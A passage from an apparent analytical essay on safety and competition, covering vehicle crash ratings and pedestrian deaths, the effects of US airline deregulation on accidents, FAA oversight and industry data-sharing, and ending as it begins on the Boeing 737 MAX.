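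Leaving weight out of the ratings therefore seems sensible. It keeps useful information from buyers, but they could use that information to shift danger to other people. Still, leaving it out does little to restrain vehicle weight. The estimated saving is less than one six-hundredth of Anderson and Auffhammer's $136 billion, though the two figures cover different things. The 7-pound estimate also depends on an assumed curve relating weight to the risk of death, and nobody has tried a rating that includes weight. Buyers can see how big a vehicle is without any rating, and many will go on choosing large ones.

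### People outside the vehicle

Pedestrians have no crumple zone and no say in which vehicle hits them. Jackson, Raymond and Macek (2026), in *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State*, a report for the association of state highway safety offices, give these federal figures for the United States:

| Year | Pedestrian deaths | Share of all traffic deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5,496 | 15.5% |
| 2018 | 6,374 | 17.3% |
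| 2020 | 6,565 | 16.8% |
| 2022 | 7,593 | 17.8% |
| 2024 | 7,080 | 18.0% |

Pedestrian deaths rose by 38 percent from 2015 to 2022 and have since fallen. State figures, which run slightly higher than federal ones, point to 6,732 deaths in 2025, down 7 percent from the year before. Pedestrians' share of all traffic deaths has not fallen.

Tall vehicles are part of the reason. Jackson and colleagues cite an IIHS study in which pedestrians hit by vehicles with tall, blunt front ends had a 43.6 percent higher risk of death than those hit by vehicles with low, sloped ones. Streetsblog USA's *Six Reasons Why SUVs and Pick-Ups Are So Deadly* (2024) cites another study, of American crashes, that found pedestrians were 70 percent more likely to die when hit by a pickup than by a car, and twice as likely when hit by a large SUV. A low front hits the legs and tends to roll a person onto the hood. Monfort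 explains that a tall front hits the torso or head and is more likely to throw the person forward, where the vehicle may run them over.

Vehicle design can't explain everything about pedestrian deaths. In 2024, more than three-quarters of them happened in the dark, and 62 percent happened where there was no sidewalk. Deaths also fell for three years while, according to Jackson and colleagues, vehicles were getting larger and heavier. Light trucks struck half of the pedestrians who died in 2024, but that share means little unless we know how much of the traffic they made up.

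NHTSA's new pedestrian tests fire child- and adult-size dummy heads at the hood and windshield area. They also test the upper leg against the front edge of the hood and the whole lower limb against the bumper. A yellow box on the car's page shows the result, but NHTSA gives stars only for frontal crashes, side crashes and rollovers, so a vehicle can fail the pedestrian test and still have five stars. The law firm Sidley says in its note *NHTSA Delays Implementing Updates to the Five-Star Safety Ratings Program (NCAP)* that the newly added driver-assistance features also earn separate credit and do not affect the overall rating.

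Rating pedestrian protection in a separate box raises v, but w stays near zero, as it does for any measure that protects only pedestrians. Some buyers will care anyway, perhaps because their own children walk to school, but the box relies on their goodwill. Euro NCAP has counted pedestrian protection towards its overall stars since 2009, so a European manufacturer that wants five stars to attract buyers concerned for their own safety must also protect pedestrians. The effect of this rule on deaths is hard to isolate, since European law also requires some pedestrian protection.

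IIHS has done something similar with braking. A vehicle needs at least an acceptable rating for avoiding pedestrians to win any of its 2026 awards. None of the award requirements covers the height or shape of the vehicle's front end.

### Features that protect both groups

Car buyers and people outside the car often benefit from the same equipment. Automatic emergency braking can prevent a driver from hitting the car in front and, with suitable sensors and software, can also stop for a pedestrian. Once a manufacturer has installed the system for its customers, protecting other people should cost much less than starting from scratch. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary promise to put automatic braking on nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States.

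Crash-avoidance equipment does not always work well. In October 2026, IIHS (2026) published its first crash-avoidance ratings for cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups, the vehicles that do the most damage when they hit someone, and many of the ratings were marginal or poor. At least one vehicle did well in each test, so effective technology exists.

Automatic braking also works less well in the dark, when most pedestrian deaths happen. The federal braking rule that NHTSA wants to postpone should help. Perez reports that it would require systems to intervene for pedestrians at up to 45 mph. Some crashes will still happen, and hood height will matter as much in those as it does now.

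## US airlines after 1978: what happened to accidents

In 1978, Congress exposed US airlines to much stronger competition. Passengers then had nothing like the crash ratings that car buyers got, so the airlines are a test of how competition affects safety when customers can hardly see it. Because the change has a definite date, researchers can compare accidents before and after it.

### What Congress freed and what it kept

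For forty years, the federal Civil Aeronautics Board had controlled the business side of interstate flying. According to *Airline Safety After Deregulation* (Oster, 2012), the Board based fares loosely on average cost and rarely let an airline onto a route that another airline already served. It also made airlines keep running unprofitable services, particularly to small towns.

In October 1978 the U.S. Congress passed the *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978*, which phased these controls out. Kansas State University's *Major Provisions of the Airline Deregulation Act* describes how the change began:

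- Fares: without asking the Board, an airline could charge up to 5 percent more than a standard fare, or up to 50 percent less.
- Routes: each airline could add one route a year without review.
- Entry: a new airline had to show that it was fit, willing and able to fly, but no longer that the public needed it. Control over entry ended altogether in December 1981.
- Exit: airlines could leave unprofitable towns, though the government guaranteed those towns a basic service for ten years.

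The Board lost its power over domestic fares in January 1983 and closed two years later.

Congress left the safety rules alone. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept certifying aircraft, pilots and airlines and inspecting maintenance. Under the Act, safety was to be "the highest priority in air commerce", and the Secretary of Transportation had to report every year on how deregulation was affecting it. An early report, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *The Effect of the Airline Deregulation Act on the Level of Air Safety* (1980), found that accident rates on small "commuter" airlines in 1979 were similar to those of the previous four years, despite rapid growth in traffic.

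Large airlines competed more on price, while the legal minimum for their safety did not change. The minimum for commuter airlines rose in 1978, when the FAA tightened their rules on maintenance, training and pilot qualifications. Oster describes this as the end of an effort that began in the early 1970s and had nothing to do with deregulation. Any comparison of commuter airlines before and after 1978 therefore mixes the effects of deregulation with those of the stricter rules.

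### Fewer accidents after 1978

Flying became safer after the Act by almost every measure. Barnett and Higgins calculated that the risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86 (cited in Rose's 1991 survey of the research, *Fear of Flying?*).

If price competition had led airlines to skimp on maintenance, accidents that began with an equipment failure should have become more common. Oster and Zorn (1987), in *Deregulation's Impact On Airline Safety*, sorted accidents by the event that started each one. For the established jet airlines they found these rates per million departures:

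| What started the accident | 1970–78 | 1979–85 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure | 1.49 | 0.43 | −71% |
| Passenger's seat belt not fastened | 1.49 | 0.68 | −54% |
| Weather | 0.82 | 0.33 | −60% |
| Pilot error | 0.54 | 0.21 | −61% |
| Air traffic control | 0.26 | 0.11 | −58% |
| Ground crew error | 0.23 | 0.11 | −52% |
| Private aircraft nearby | 0.10 | 0.04 | −60% |
| Other | 0.39 | 0.50 | +28% |
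| Total | 5.28 | 2.42 | −54% |

Accidents caused by equipment failure fell the most, although critics of deregulation had predicted the opposite. The "other" category may have grown because Oster and Zorn included in it nine recent accidents whose causes investigators had not yet published.

The table doesn't show whether maintenance got worse, because better aircraft could have hidden the effect. A study by Kennet, which Rose also describes, examined the complete histories of 42 jet engines at seven airlines. After deregulation, the engines went longer between shop visits but were no more likely to shut down. At least on these engines, the airlines seem to have cut maintenance that was doing little good.

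The largest established airlines did not improve on one measure, passenger deaths per million boardings, which was 0.36 before 1979 and 0.38 afterwards. Their fatal accidents nevertheless fell from 0.38 to 0.22 per million departures. A single crash can dominate a count of deaths. In May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 crashed at Chicago and killed 273 people.

Safety had been improving for decades, so the fall after 1978 has to be compared with the one already under way. Rose (1987), in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, did this with data for 1955–86 and the equation

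ln(accident rate) = B₀ + B₁ · time + B₂ · D

where D is 0 before 1978 and 1 from then on. B₁ measures the long-run trend, and B₂ would be positive if accidents had jumped above it after deregulation. The accident rate per departure fell by about 6.4 percent a year, and B₂ was too close to zero to distinguish from chance. The total number of accidents was about 30 percent below its trend. When Rose extended the data to 1990, she still found no break in the accident rate, whether she looked for a sudden jump or a gradual drift. But the rates for 1987 to 1990 were slightly above the trend, and she advised keeping watch.

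### Level accident rates and falling death rates

Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, repeated the regressions with six more years of data, up to 1996, and again found no break in the trend. The results were less reassuring when he fitted a trend to the years 1960–78 alone and extended it forward. Accidents per departure had levelled off and were well above the extended trend, while deaths per passenger-mile had kept falling along theirs until a run of bad crashes in 1994–96.

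| Decade | Accidents per departure, average change per year | Deaths per passenger-mile, average change per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | −0.4% | −3.7% |
| 1960s | −5.6% | −14.1% |
| 1970s | −8.2% | −7.4% |
| 1980s | −2.1% | −4.3% (1980s and 1990s together) |
| 1990s | +0.8% | |

Both trends can be right, because the two rates measure different things. Roughly,

deaths per passenger-mile = a · f / m

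where a is the number of accidents per flight, f is the average share of the people on board who die in an accident, and m is the average length of a trip in miles. The death rate can fall while a stays the same, provided that crashes become more survivable or trips become longer.

The average trip grew from 825 miles in 1978 to 990, which by itself lowers deaths per mile by 17 percent. The share of passengers on board killed in an average accident also fell, from 80 percent in the 1950s to less than 40 percent by the 1990s. If that share had fallen by a fifth since 1978, for example, the two changes together would have cut deaths per mile by a third, even if no accidents had been prevented.

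Longer trips improve the accident rate per mile more than they improve safety, because adding miles in the middle of a flight adds little danger. According to Oster's figures, cruising takes up 57 percent of flying time but accounts for only 6 percent of accidents, while landing takes 1 percent of the time and accounts for 46 percent of accidents. Barnett and Higgins measured risk per flight, so longer trips do not explain their result.

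Savage's table also shows that Oster and Zorn's 54 percent figure overstates how much safety improved after 1978. Accident rates were already falling by about 8 percent a year in the 1970s. At that pace, the 1979 rate would have been about a third below the 1970–78 average, before new competition could have had much effect.

Whether the levelling off counts against deregulation depends on what would have happened without it. The trend from 1960 to 1978 is steep because airlines were replacing propeller aircraft with jets, which they could do only once, and the government was improving air traffic control. Rose's trend started in 1955, so it included some of the slower progress before jets, which is probably one reason her later figures looked closer to normal.

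Savage's own explanation is that safety technology did not improve. Boeing 727s and DC-9s were still the most important part of the domestic fleet in 1996, as they had been in 1980. He thought it a stretch to argue that competition had left the airlines too poor to replace them, because the jets were a successful design, fuel had become cheaper, and the government's attempts to modernise air traffic control would probably have gone badly however fares were regulated. This is a judgement about what would have happened without deregulation, but no one seems to have produced evidence that competition held the technology back.

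### Profit margins and accidents

Particular airlines can have problems that industry totals don't show, so Rose compared the accidents of 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins, the share of revenue left after operating costs. A margin 5 percentage points higher, such as 10 percent instead of 5, was associated with about 5 percent fewer accidents the next year and over 15 percent fewer fatal ones. Evans studied nearly 100 airlines and found the same relationship for total accidents.

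The link between profitability and safety was strongest among small and mid-size airlines and weak or absent among the very largest. In reports of less serious incidents, a profit margin 5 percentage points higher was associated with about 20 percent fewer incidents at the smallest airlines in the sample. At the largest airlines, higher profits were associated with more incidents. Rose suggests that large airlines differ because they can borrow more easily in bad years and because the FAA may watch them more closely.

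Shareholders of a struggling airline may prefer to save on maintenance and risk an accident, because they lose only their shares if the airline goes bankrupt. In the rule for a profit-seeking firm, this limited liability caps L, the penalties a firm expects for an unsafe product. But shareholders of an airline in trouble often hope that a competitor will buy it, and a crash would lower the sale price. We can't tell from theory which motive is stronger.

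Savage questioned how far these results apply to deregulation. About three-quarters of Rose's data came from before 1978, when the Board still controlled fares. Richer airlines may simply have bought the safer new jets sooner. And when Rose looked at the industry as a whole, low-profit years did not have more accidents.

In a 1986 survey by their union, 10 percent of pilots said that airlines frequently pressed them to fly when equipment required by the rules was not working, and another 40 percent said this happened sometimes. The union had its own reasons to dislike deregulation. But Moses and Savage found that pilots at loss-making airlines were more likely to think deregulation had harmed safety, a pattern that general dislike would not obviously produce. Savage thought the country had been "lucky" that no airline on the verge of collapse had a major fatal crash in the early 1980s. More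 recently, Stamolampros found in *Economic pressures on airlines' safety performance* that US airline accidents and incidents vary with general economic conditions, more likely because of managers' decisions than because of the state of their staff.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses airlines as a warning about AI. It says that early commercial airlines with thin profit margins "sometimes cut corners on safety procedures" to keep fares competitive, and that general-purpose AI has a similar cost structure, since a model is very expensive to develop but cheap to supply to each extra user. Rose's results support the narrower claim that thin margins went with more accidents mainly at smaller airlines, even when the government set fares. The example therefore applies better to weak companies short of money than to market leaders.

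### The new airlines

Barnett and Higgins thought that newcomers had held back the improvement. In 1979–86, a passenger's risk of dying on a flight was 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on 19 new jet airlines. Given the overall risk of 1 in 7.4 million, these rates imply that the newcomers operated about 5 percent of the flights and accounted for about 40 percent of the risk.

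That high rate comes from only three crashes. Sixteen of the 19 airlines had no passenger deaths on domestic flights, and the other three had one fatal accident each. The new airlines flew so little that one crash fewer would have lowered the rate to roughly 1 in 1.3 million. Oster and Zorn, who also counted three fatal accidents among new jet airlines up to 1985, calculated that established airlines would have had about one in the same number of flights. If the true average is one accident in that many flights, three or more will happen by chance about 8 percent of the time.

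It is also unclear which airlines were new. Oster names the three in his data as World, Midwest Express and Air Florida. World was new to scheduled flights but had long flown charters with the type of aircraft it crashed at Boston. Air Florida is a better example of what people feared, since Savage blames its 1982 crash in Washington partly on poor certification of its pilots. When Oster separated the completely new airlines from former charter and single-state ones, the completely new airlines had 1.49 fatal accidents per million departures and the others had 0.50, but those rates were based on two crashes and one crash respectively.

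New airlines do not look dangerous in the much larger counts of all accidents. Kanafani and Keeler found no significant difference between new and established airlines in 1982–85, and Evans estimated that new airlines had fewer than half as many accidents as comparable established ones. Rose, however, found that airlines with more flying experience had fewer fatal accidents and fewer incidents. Inexperience may make a crash more likely to be severe, but the early data are too limited to be sure.

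The FAA meanwhile struggled to keep up. The number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, while the number of inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5. An FAA official later admitted that the agency had skipped most routine inspections while it certified new airlines. Congress had kept the safety rules, and although the government did much less to enforce them for several years, accident rates in that period were not unusual.

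A second wave of new airlines arrived in the early 1990s, and the best known was ValuJet. In 1996 one of its DC-9s caught fire in flight and crashed near Miami, killing all 110 people on board. Reports then emerged of poor maintenance and earlier problems in flight. ValuJet had to stop flying for a time, and senior FAA officials retired or resigned.

In 1991–95, before the ValuJet crash, new jet airlines had 7.59 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with 5.05 for established ones, so ValuJet was not a complete outlier. The GAO, Congress's audit office, also found more incidents and enforcement actions at jet airlines with less than five years of experience. But the newcomers' pilots broke fewer flying rules. Savage called his comparison a quick one, but the evidence against new jet airlines is stronger than the evidence against the first group.

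### Small towns and the road

Deregulation also let the large airlines stop flying to unprofitable towns, and commuter airlines took over many of those routes with smaller propeller planes. In 1979–85, commuter passengers were more than three times as likely to die per boarding as passengers on the largest jet airlines.

The difference in risk between jets and commuter airlines was smaller for the towns where commuter airlines replaced jets. The replacements were mostly the larger, safer commuter airlines, and their flights made fewer stops and so fewer take-offs and landings. After adjusting for both, Rose puts the risk of death per million trips at 0.60 by jet and 0.87 by large commuter airline. The risk by car was between 1.9 and 2.3. Flights also became more than twice as frequent, so some people who would have driven to the nearest large airport now flew there.

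Cheaper fares had the same effect across the country. Savage set the resulting lives saved on the road against the harm in the air:

| Effect of deregulation | Change in deaths per year |
|---|---|
| New jet airlines | +1.3 |
| Jet airlines in financial trouble | +2.5 |
| Commuter planes replacing jets | +5.2 to +8 |
| Less driving | −205 to −307 |

The first three lines, each calculated by simple multiplication, add up to between 9 and 12 extra deaths a year. For example, new airlines flew 145,000 departures a year, and large airlines had 17.7 deaths per million departures. If the new airlines' death rate was 50% higher, they had about 1.3 more deaths a year than established airlines would have had on the same flights.

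Savage's estimate in the second line is probably too low. He assumed that deaths rise in proportion to all accidents, but in Rose's data fatal accidents were about three times as sensitive to profit margins as accidents overall. Using Rose's figure would raise the estimate from 2.5 to about 7 or 8.

The road estimate comes from Bylow and Savage's model of American driving from 1965 to 1988. They estimated that deregulation lowered fares by 8.6 percent and increased departures by 6.7 percent, and that Americans drove 2.2 percent fewer miles as a result. They accounted for flyers tending to be safer drivers than average.

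Estimates of the lives saved by people flying instead of driving vary a lot. McKenzie and Warner put the saving at about 1,700 lives a year. Rose found this implausible because former drivers would have to account for most of the growth in air travel, but she added that even a fifth of that effect would save more than 300 lives a year. The true number could be well below 200 and still be many times larger than the harm in the air.

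Competition saved lives on the road because cheaper tickets led people to fly instead of drive. This doesn't show whether airlines took more or less care, and the same benefit can occur only in industries whose customers would otherwise choose something more dangerous.

### The record up to 2025

At a conference in 1987, some critics of the early studies argued that the damage would come later. They said airlines had built up a stock of safety under regulation, in well-trained crews and carefully maintained aircraft, and were now using it up. The worry was reasonable, because changes in training and maintenance take years to affect accident rates. A presidential commission found no evidence for it in 1988, but that was still early.

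The long-run record is strong evidence against it. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety*, calculated the risk of death per passenger boarding worldwide:

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk has fallen by about 7 percent a year, halving each decade. In the safest countries, including the United States, it was about 1 in 80 million in 2018–22. Safety measures left over from 1978 could not have kept the risk low for that long, let alone reduced it further.

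The table also doesn't show that competition made flying safer. It covers the whole world, and governments outside the US opened their airlines to competition at different times and to different degrees. Such a widespread decline more likely came from things that airlines everywhere could adopt, such as better aircraft and training.

IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 394 deaths on board worldwide in 2025, up from 244 in 2024. Two crashes caused 77 percent of the 2025 deaths. In January a regional jet flown by PSA Airlines collided with an Army helicopter near Washington, killing all 64 people on the jet, and later that year an Air India crash killed 241 people on board. There were 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights, or 1.32 per million, slightly above the five-year average of 1.27. North American airlines had 1.68 per million, above their own average of 1.33.

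Fatal accidents are so rare that a single year's figures are a weak measure of safety. According to IATA, the rate fell from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–25. The Washington collision was a serious failure, but it happened 46 years after the Act, and linking it to the deregulation of fares and routes would require separate evidence.

### How much competition slowed the gain

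The airlines best fit the second of the three possible meanings of "improved together", in which competition did not prevent the gain in safety but contributed little to it. Accidents were already falling quickly before 1978, for reasons that had little to do with fares.

Commuter airlines may be a partial exception. Their passenger death rate fell from 2.65 per million boardings in 1970–78 to 0.38 in 1986–88. Growing traffic, some of it due to deregulation, led them to replace small piston-engined planes with larger, safer turboprops. But the stricter rules of 1978 took effect in the same years, and Oster and Zorn attribute most of the early improvement to those rules.

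Competition probably also slowed the improvement in safety a little. About 110 passengers a year were dying in US airline crashes in the mid-1990s, so 9 to 12 extra deaths a year would be roughly a tenth of the total. The studies that found no break in the trend do not rule this out, because accident rates vary so much from year to year that an effect of that size would be very hard to detect. A much larger slowdown is possible only if deregulation caused the levelling off after 1980, and the case for that is weak. With the FAA's rules still in place, though not always well enforced, fierce price competition seems to have done limited damage to safety, even though passengers could not see that aspect of quality.

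## Why airline safety held, and why it failed with the Boeing 737 MAX

After 1978, passengers could compare fares but not maintenance, so they could avoid a careless airline only after it had a crash. Fear of losing customers this way may have kept airlines careful. Federal rules and inspectors may also have held them to a standard, and airlines learned from one another's accidents. Of these explanations, the fear of losing customers has the weakest evidence.

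### What a crash costs an airline

An airline's shares usually fall slightly after a fatal crash. Rose describes two studies of the drop. Borenstein and Zimmerman examined 62 fatal accidents with passengers on board between 1962 and 1985. Shares fell by an average of 1.3 percent on the first trading day and 1.5 percent over two days, a loss of about $12 million in 1990 prices. Mitchell and Maloney looked at 34 crashes caused by pilot error and found a two-day fall of 2.3 percent, or about $31 million. The fall was about half as large when the airline was not at fault, but that estimate is too imprecise to show that investors distinguish between the two kinds of crash.

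Higher insurance premiums account for a third to a half of the loss that Mitchell and Maloney found. But Moses and Savage write in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* (1990) that insurers usually base premiums on the whole industry's record. Both can be right if insurers charge an airline more after a crash but cannot identify a careless airline beforehand. An airline could then save on maintenance for years without paying more for insurance.

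Borenstein and Zimmerman found that airlines lost almost no passengers after crashes in 1960–77. After 13 accidents in 1978–85, they estimated that airlines lost traffic equal to 10 to 15 percent of one month's total, most of it within two months. Deregulation may have increased the loss by giving passengers more airlines to switch to. But the 1978–85 estimate is so imprecise that the true loss could be close to zero. It also implies that each crash cost the airline more than $100 million in revenue. That is several times the fall in the airline's share value, though investors should have noticed a loss of that size.

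By a rough calculation, these penalties add little to the cost of an ordinary flight. The established jet airlines had 0.22 fatal accidents per million departures in 1979–85. At $12 million per accident, the expected loss is less than $3 per flight, and at $100 million it is $22. An airline that halved its risk of a fatal crash would have saved an average of about $1 to $11 per flight, which would not pay for much extra maintenance.

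Passengers do not avoid a suspect type of aircraft for long either. In July 1989 a United Airlines DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, and early reports pointed to the design of its hydraulics. Barnett, Menighetti and Prete studied bookings on 14 routes and found that about one in three passengers who would normally have chosen a DC-10 avoided it in the first two weeks. Within eight weeks, the DC-10's share of bookings was back to within 10 percent of its earlier level. An earlier study of the 1979 DC-10 crash in Chicago compared the six months before the crash with the six months after it on 18 routes and found no systematic change.

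Rose does not accept these findings as proof that reputation disciplines airlines. The strongest reaction in this research followed the Chicago crash. McDonnell Douglas, which made the DC-10, lost about 10 percent of its share value in four days, and another 10 percent when the FAA grounded every DC-10. Investors may have been reacting mainly to what the regulator had done or might do next, such as ordering expensive modifications. In the rule for a profit-seeking firm, that would be part of L, the penalties a firm expects, rather than evidence that buyers can see safety.

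Her other objection is that a weak reaction to crashes fits two opposite explanations. Passengers may be unable to judge airlines and so ignore the evidence. Or they may trust every airline to be careful, treat a single crash as bad luck, and be ready to abandon any airline they catch cheating. If that threat worked perfectly, no airline would cheat, so nobody would see passengers carry it out.

ValuJet, the low-cost airline whose DC-9 crashed in 1996, offers a little support for the second explanation. It merged with a smaller airline the next year and took that airline's name, AirTran, presumably because its own name had become a liability. But the FAA had also grounded ValuJet, so even here it is hard to separate the effect of passengers' reactions from the effect of the grounding.

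### Rules and inspectors

Commuter airlines provide the best evidence that regulation made flying safer. Stricter rules in 1978 included the first minimum equipment requirements for commuter flights. Passenger deaths then fell, and Rose reports that most of the drop was in accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather, the kinds such rules should prevent.

Some commuter airlines had reached a high standard without the new rules. Those in the system run by Allegheny, a jet airline later called USAir, had about as good a safety record as the jet airlines in 1970–80, while commuter airlines in general did much worse. Rose doubts that easier routes and better equipment fully explain this. Allegheny had its own reputation to protect and, unlike a passenger, could inspect its partners. Reputation may work better when the company protecting it can check the partners it relies on.

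Moses and Savage offer a way to separate the effects of competition from those of weak government. They write the level of safety as

S = f(E, B, C)

where E is the economic incentives that airlines face, B is surveillance (safety standards, inspections and penalties), and C is infrastructure such as runways and air traffic control. Deregulation changes E. If the government adjusts B and C to suit the new conditions, any remaining loss of safety is the real effect of deregulation. If it fails to adjust them, safety may fall further, but that part of the loss is the government's fault.

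The government did fail to adjust. The FAA was short of inspectors in the early 1980s, partly because of staff cuts that began in the early 1970s and continued until January 1984. Stricter rules for commuter airlines made the shortage worse, because the FAA had to recertify about 4,000 small operators and had less time to check whether airlines were following the rules.

Infrastructure fell behind too. By the late 1980s, there were 28 percent more flights than at deregulation, but still fewer air traffic controllers than before the government fired most of them for striking in 1981. Pilots reported 41 percent more near collisions in the air per departure in 1987 than in 1980, though these reports are voluntary and pilots may file more of them when the subject is in the news.

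Official investigators partly blamed weak FAA surveillance for Air Florida's 1982 crash in Washington and for several commuter crashes in 1985. Yet the overall accident rate was not unusual in those years, which makes it harder to give inspectors most of the credit for safe flying. Airlines may have followed the rules out of habit and professional pride, or they may have been lucky. Moses and Savage think we can probably never know how close the country came to a higher accident rate. In 1984 the FAA began to rebuild its staff and audit airlines, and it imposed record fines on some of the best-known ones.

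### Learning from everyone's accidents

The investigators could blame the FAA because they worked for a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has no rules of its own to defend. *Divided by Design* (Woolard, 2026), an undergraduate history thesis, calls this kind of separation a precondition for lasting improvement. That is hard to prove because aircraft and training were improving at the same time, but an agency that investigates its own oversight has an obvious reason to go easy on itself.

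By the 1990s, crashes were too rare for any airline to learn much from its own. At 0.22 fatal accidents per million flights, an airline with a million flights a year would have one about every four and a half years. But the worldwide accident rate had stopped falling, and Boeing expected the number of large jets to double. If both trends continued, the world would lose a large jet almost every week by 2016. To prevent this, Bozin explains in *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*, the airlines' trade association, Boeing and the main pilots' union formed a joint safety group in January 1997. Airbus, Boeing's chief rival, soon joined.

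The US industry was also under public pressure after its airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, with 841 deaths, in the 30 months to January 1997. A White House commission called for an 80 percent cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. The industry group had started without the government, but in 1998 it merged its work with the FAA's to form the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, describes CAST's method in AeroSafety World (2007).

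CAST began with the kinds of accident that killed the most people, such as pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground. A team of experts reconstructed the events in ten well-documented crashes of that kind, listed 106 measures that might have prevented them, and scored each measure by how much it would help. A second team assessed which measures were affordable and practical, then turned the best into projects, specifying who would do what, by when and at what cost. CAST repeated the process for other kinds of accident, and by 2007 it had finished 40 of its 65 projects.

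CAST cannot compel anyone, but its members send senior officials who can commit their organisations, and it expects everyone to support a measure once they have agreed on it. The FAA also backs the agreements through its inspectors, who check whether airlines have considered the risks that CAST identifies and may watch an airline more closely if it hasn't, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018). A regulator backs the nuclear industry's inspection scheme in a similar way.

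Learning from incidents as well as crashes requires people to admit mistakes. From the late 1990s the FAA developed programmes that let pilots, mechanics and controllers report errors without punishment, unless they had been reckless. In 2017 an airline crew landed on a taxiway instead of the runway and reported it. They could explain that they had seen only the taxiway lights, because a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. The airport could then fix the box before another crew made the same mistake.

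Since 2007 airlines have also pooled data from routine flights in the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) system. By 2018 its participants accounted for 99 percent of US commercial airline operations. Analysts used the pooled data to find, for example, that an alarm meant to stop pilots from flying into the ground was going off when there was no danger, and pilots were learning to ignore it. They worked out what was causing the false alarms, CAST devised two remedies, and reports of false alarms fell.

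### How much the cooperation achieved

The FAA reports that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83 percent from 1998 to 2008. It attributes this partly to CAST and partly to new aircraft, regulations and other activities. Matthews gives a figure of 73 percent by 2007, which CAST's analysts calculated by estimating how much each project would have reduced the risk of past accidents. That method is better suited to isolating CAST's contribution, but it depends on the judgement of people who designed the programme.

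CAST also began after an exceptionally bad run of crashes, so accident rates would probably have fallen somewhat even if nobody had done anything. But the worldwide risk per boarding only about halved between 1988–97 and 1998–2007, so the US improved faster than would be expected from the aircraft and technology available to everyone. Cooperation probably explains part of the difference, though nobody has measured how much.

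CAST itself estimated that the programme cost $540 million over 13 years, or about $42 million a year, and saved more than $670 million a year by reducing accidents. Even if the savings were only a quarter as large, the measures would have been well worth adopting. Airlines had not adopted them earlier, partly because no single company had the data to know which ones worked.

Cooperation has been less effective where a measure is expensive. CAST requires a good "return on safety" before it endorses a project. In 1996 a fuel vapour explosion destroyed TWA Flight 800. In testimony to the Senate, the Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, opposed fitting existing aircraft with systems to make the vapour in fuel tanks less flammable, arguing that the cost could not be justified under government guidelines (*Aviation Safety*, 2008). The FAA ordered the change later that year.

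### "Airlines do not compete on safety"

In June 2026 Sununu, head of the same trade body, now called Airlines for America, told a Senate subcommittee that "Airlines do not compete on safety." Instead, Sununu said, they share information and learn from one another's mistakes (Sununu, 2026, *Close Calls*). Speaking to a House committee about fares, however, Sununu said that deregulation had let airlines "compete aggressively on pricing".

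This seems to be an informal practice, since neither statement mentions a signed agreement between airlines. The rules for the pooled data support what the trade association says, though it has an incentive to make its members sound public-spirited. AeroSafety World reports that an agreement between ASIAS and the NTSB bars either side from using the confidential data to measure the safety of any one airline. A safety manager at US Airways could compare the airline with the industry average to find out whether it had an unusual problem at some airport, but could not see a rival's results.

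The secrecy applies even after a crash. If an airliner ran off a runway because its crew was slow to use the brakes on its wings, investigators could not publish a comparison between that crew and the industry norm. They could probably publish such a comparison if ice had blocked the fuel system, because it would concern the equipment rather than a particular airline. The board that runs ASIAS, which includes airline executives, can refuse publication, but the investigators will still have learned where to look.

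Crash-test ratings raise v, the share of buyers who can see a safety measure, while the airlines' system deliberately keeps v close to zero. As a result, passengers cannot avoid the worst airline, and that airline does not have to fear public embarrassment. But if a regulator published the pooled data as a league table, airlines would have a reason to stop contributing and pilots would have a reason to stop reporting. Keeping the data confidential makes regulators more important, because they have to deal with the bad performers that customers cannot see.

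Helping competitors avoid crashes also makes commercial sense. The Air Transport Association told the Senate in 2008 that US airlines would thrive only if flying was safe and the public believed it was. There is some evidence that airlines gain little from a rival's crash, and so lose little by helping to prevent one. Borenstein and Zimmerman found that demand for other airlines hardly changed after an accident. The eight deadliest accidents may have sent them 1 percent more passengers for a month, but their share prices did not rise. Rose questions whether so few passengers really switch, and the data are thin.

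Airlines are therefore a weaker counter-example to the race to the bottom than they first appear. Safety improved while airlines competed fiercely on fares, but they did not compete to be the safest. Price competition did limited harm partly because the companies and the government had put safety under a separate system, with legal minimums, independent investigators and shared data. Market pressure played some part, since the public's loss of confidence in the mid-1990s helped get the companies to cooperate.

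Working closely with companies can also make a regulator too lenient. Shortly before the 2008 testimony, the FAA had announced a large fine against Southwest Airlines, which had flown dozens of aircraft without required inspections for cracks. An FAA supervisor had allowed the flights to continue after the airline disclosed the lapse. The transport department's inspector general still supported voluntary disclosure, but warned that the FAA had to balance collaboration with effective oversight, which it later failed to do with Boeing.

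### How Boeing came to build the 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul jet with engines that burned about 15 percent less fuel. Airbus received more than a thousand orders for it within about a year. Boeing had been considering replacing its own short-haul jet, the 737, with an entirely new design. In July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus aircraft. The next month Boeing's board instead approved a 737 with new engines, which Boeing could deliver years sooner.

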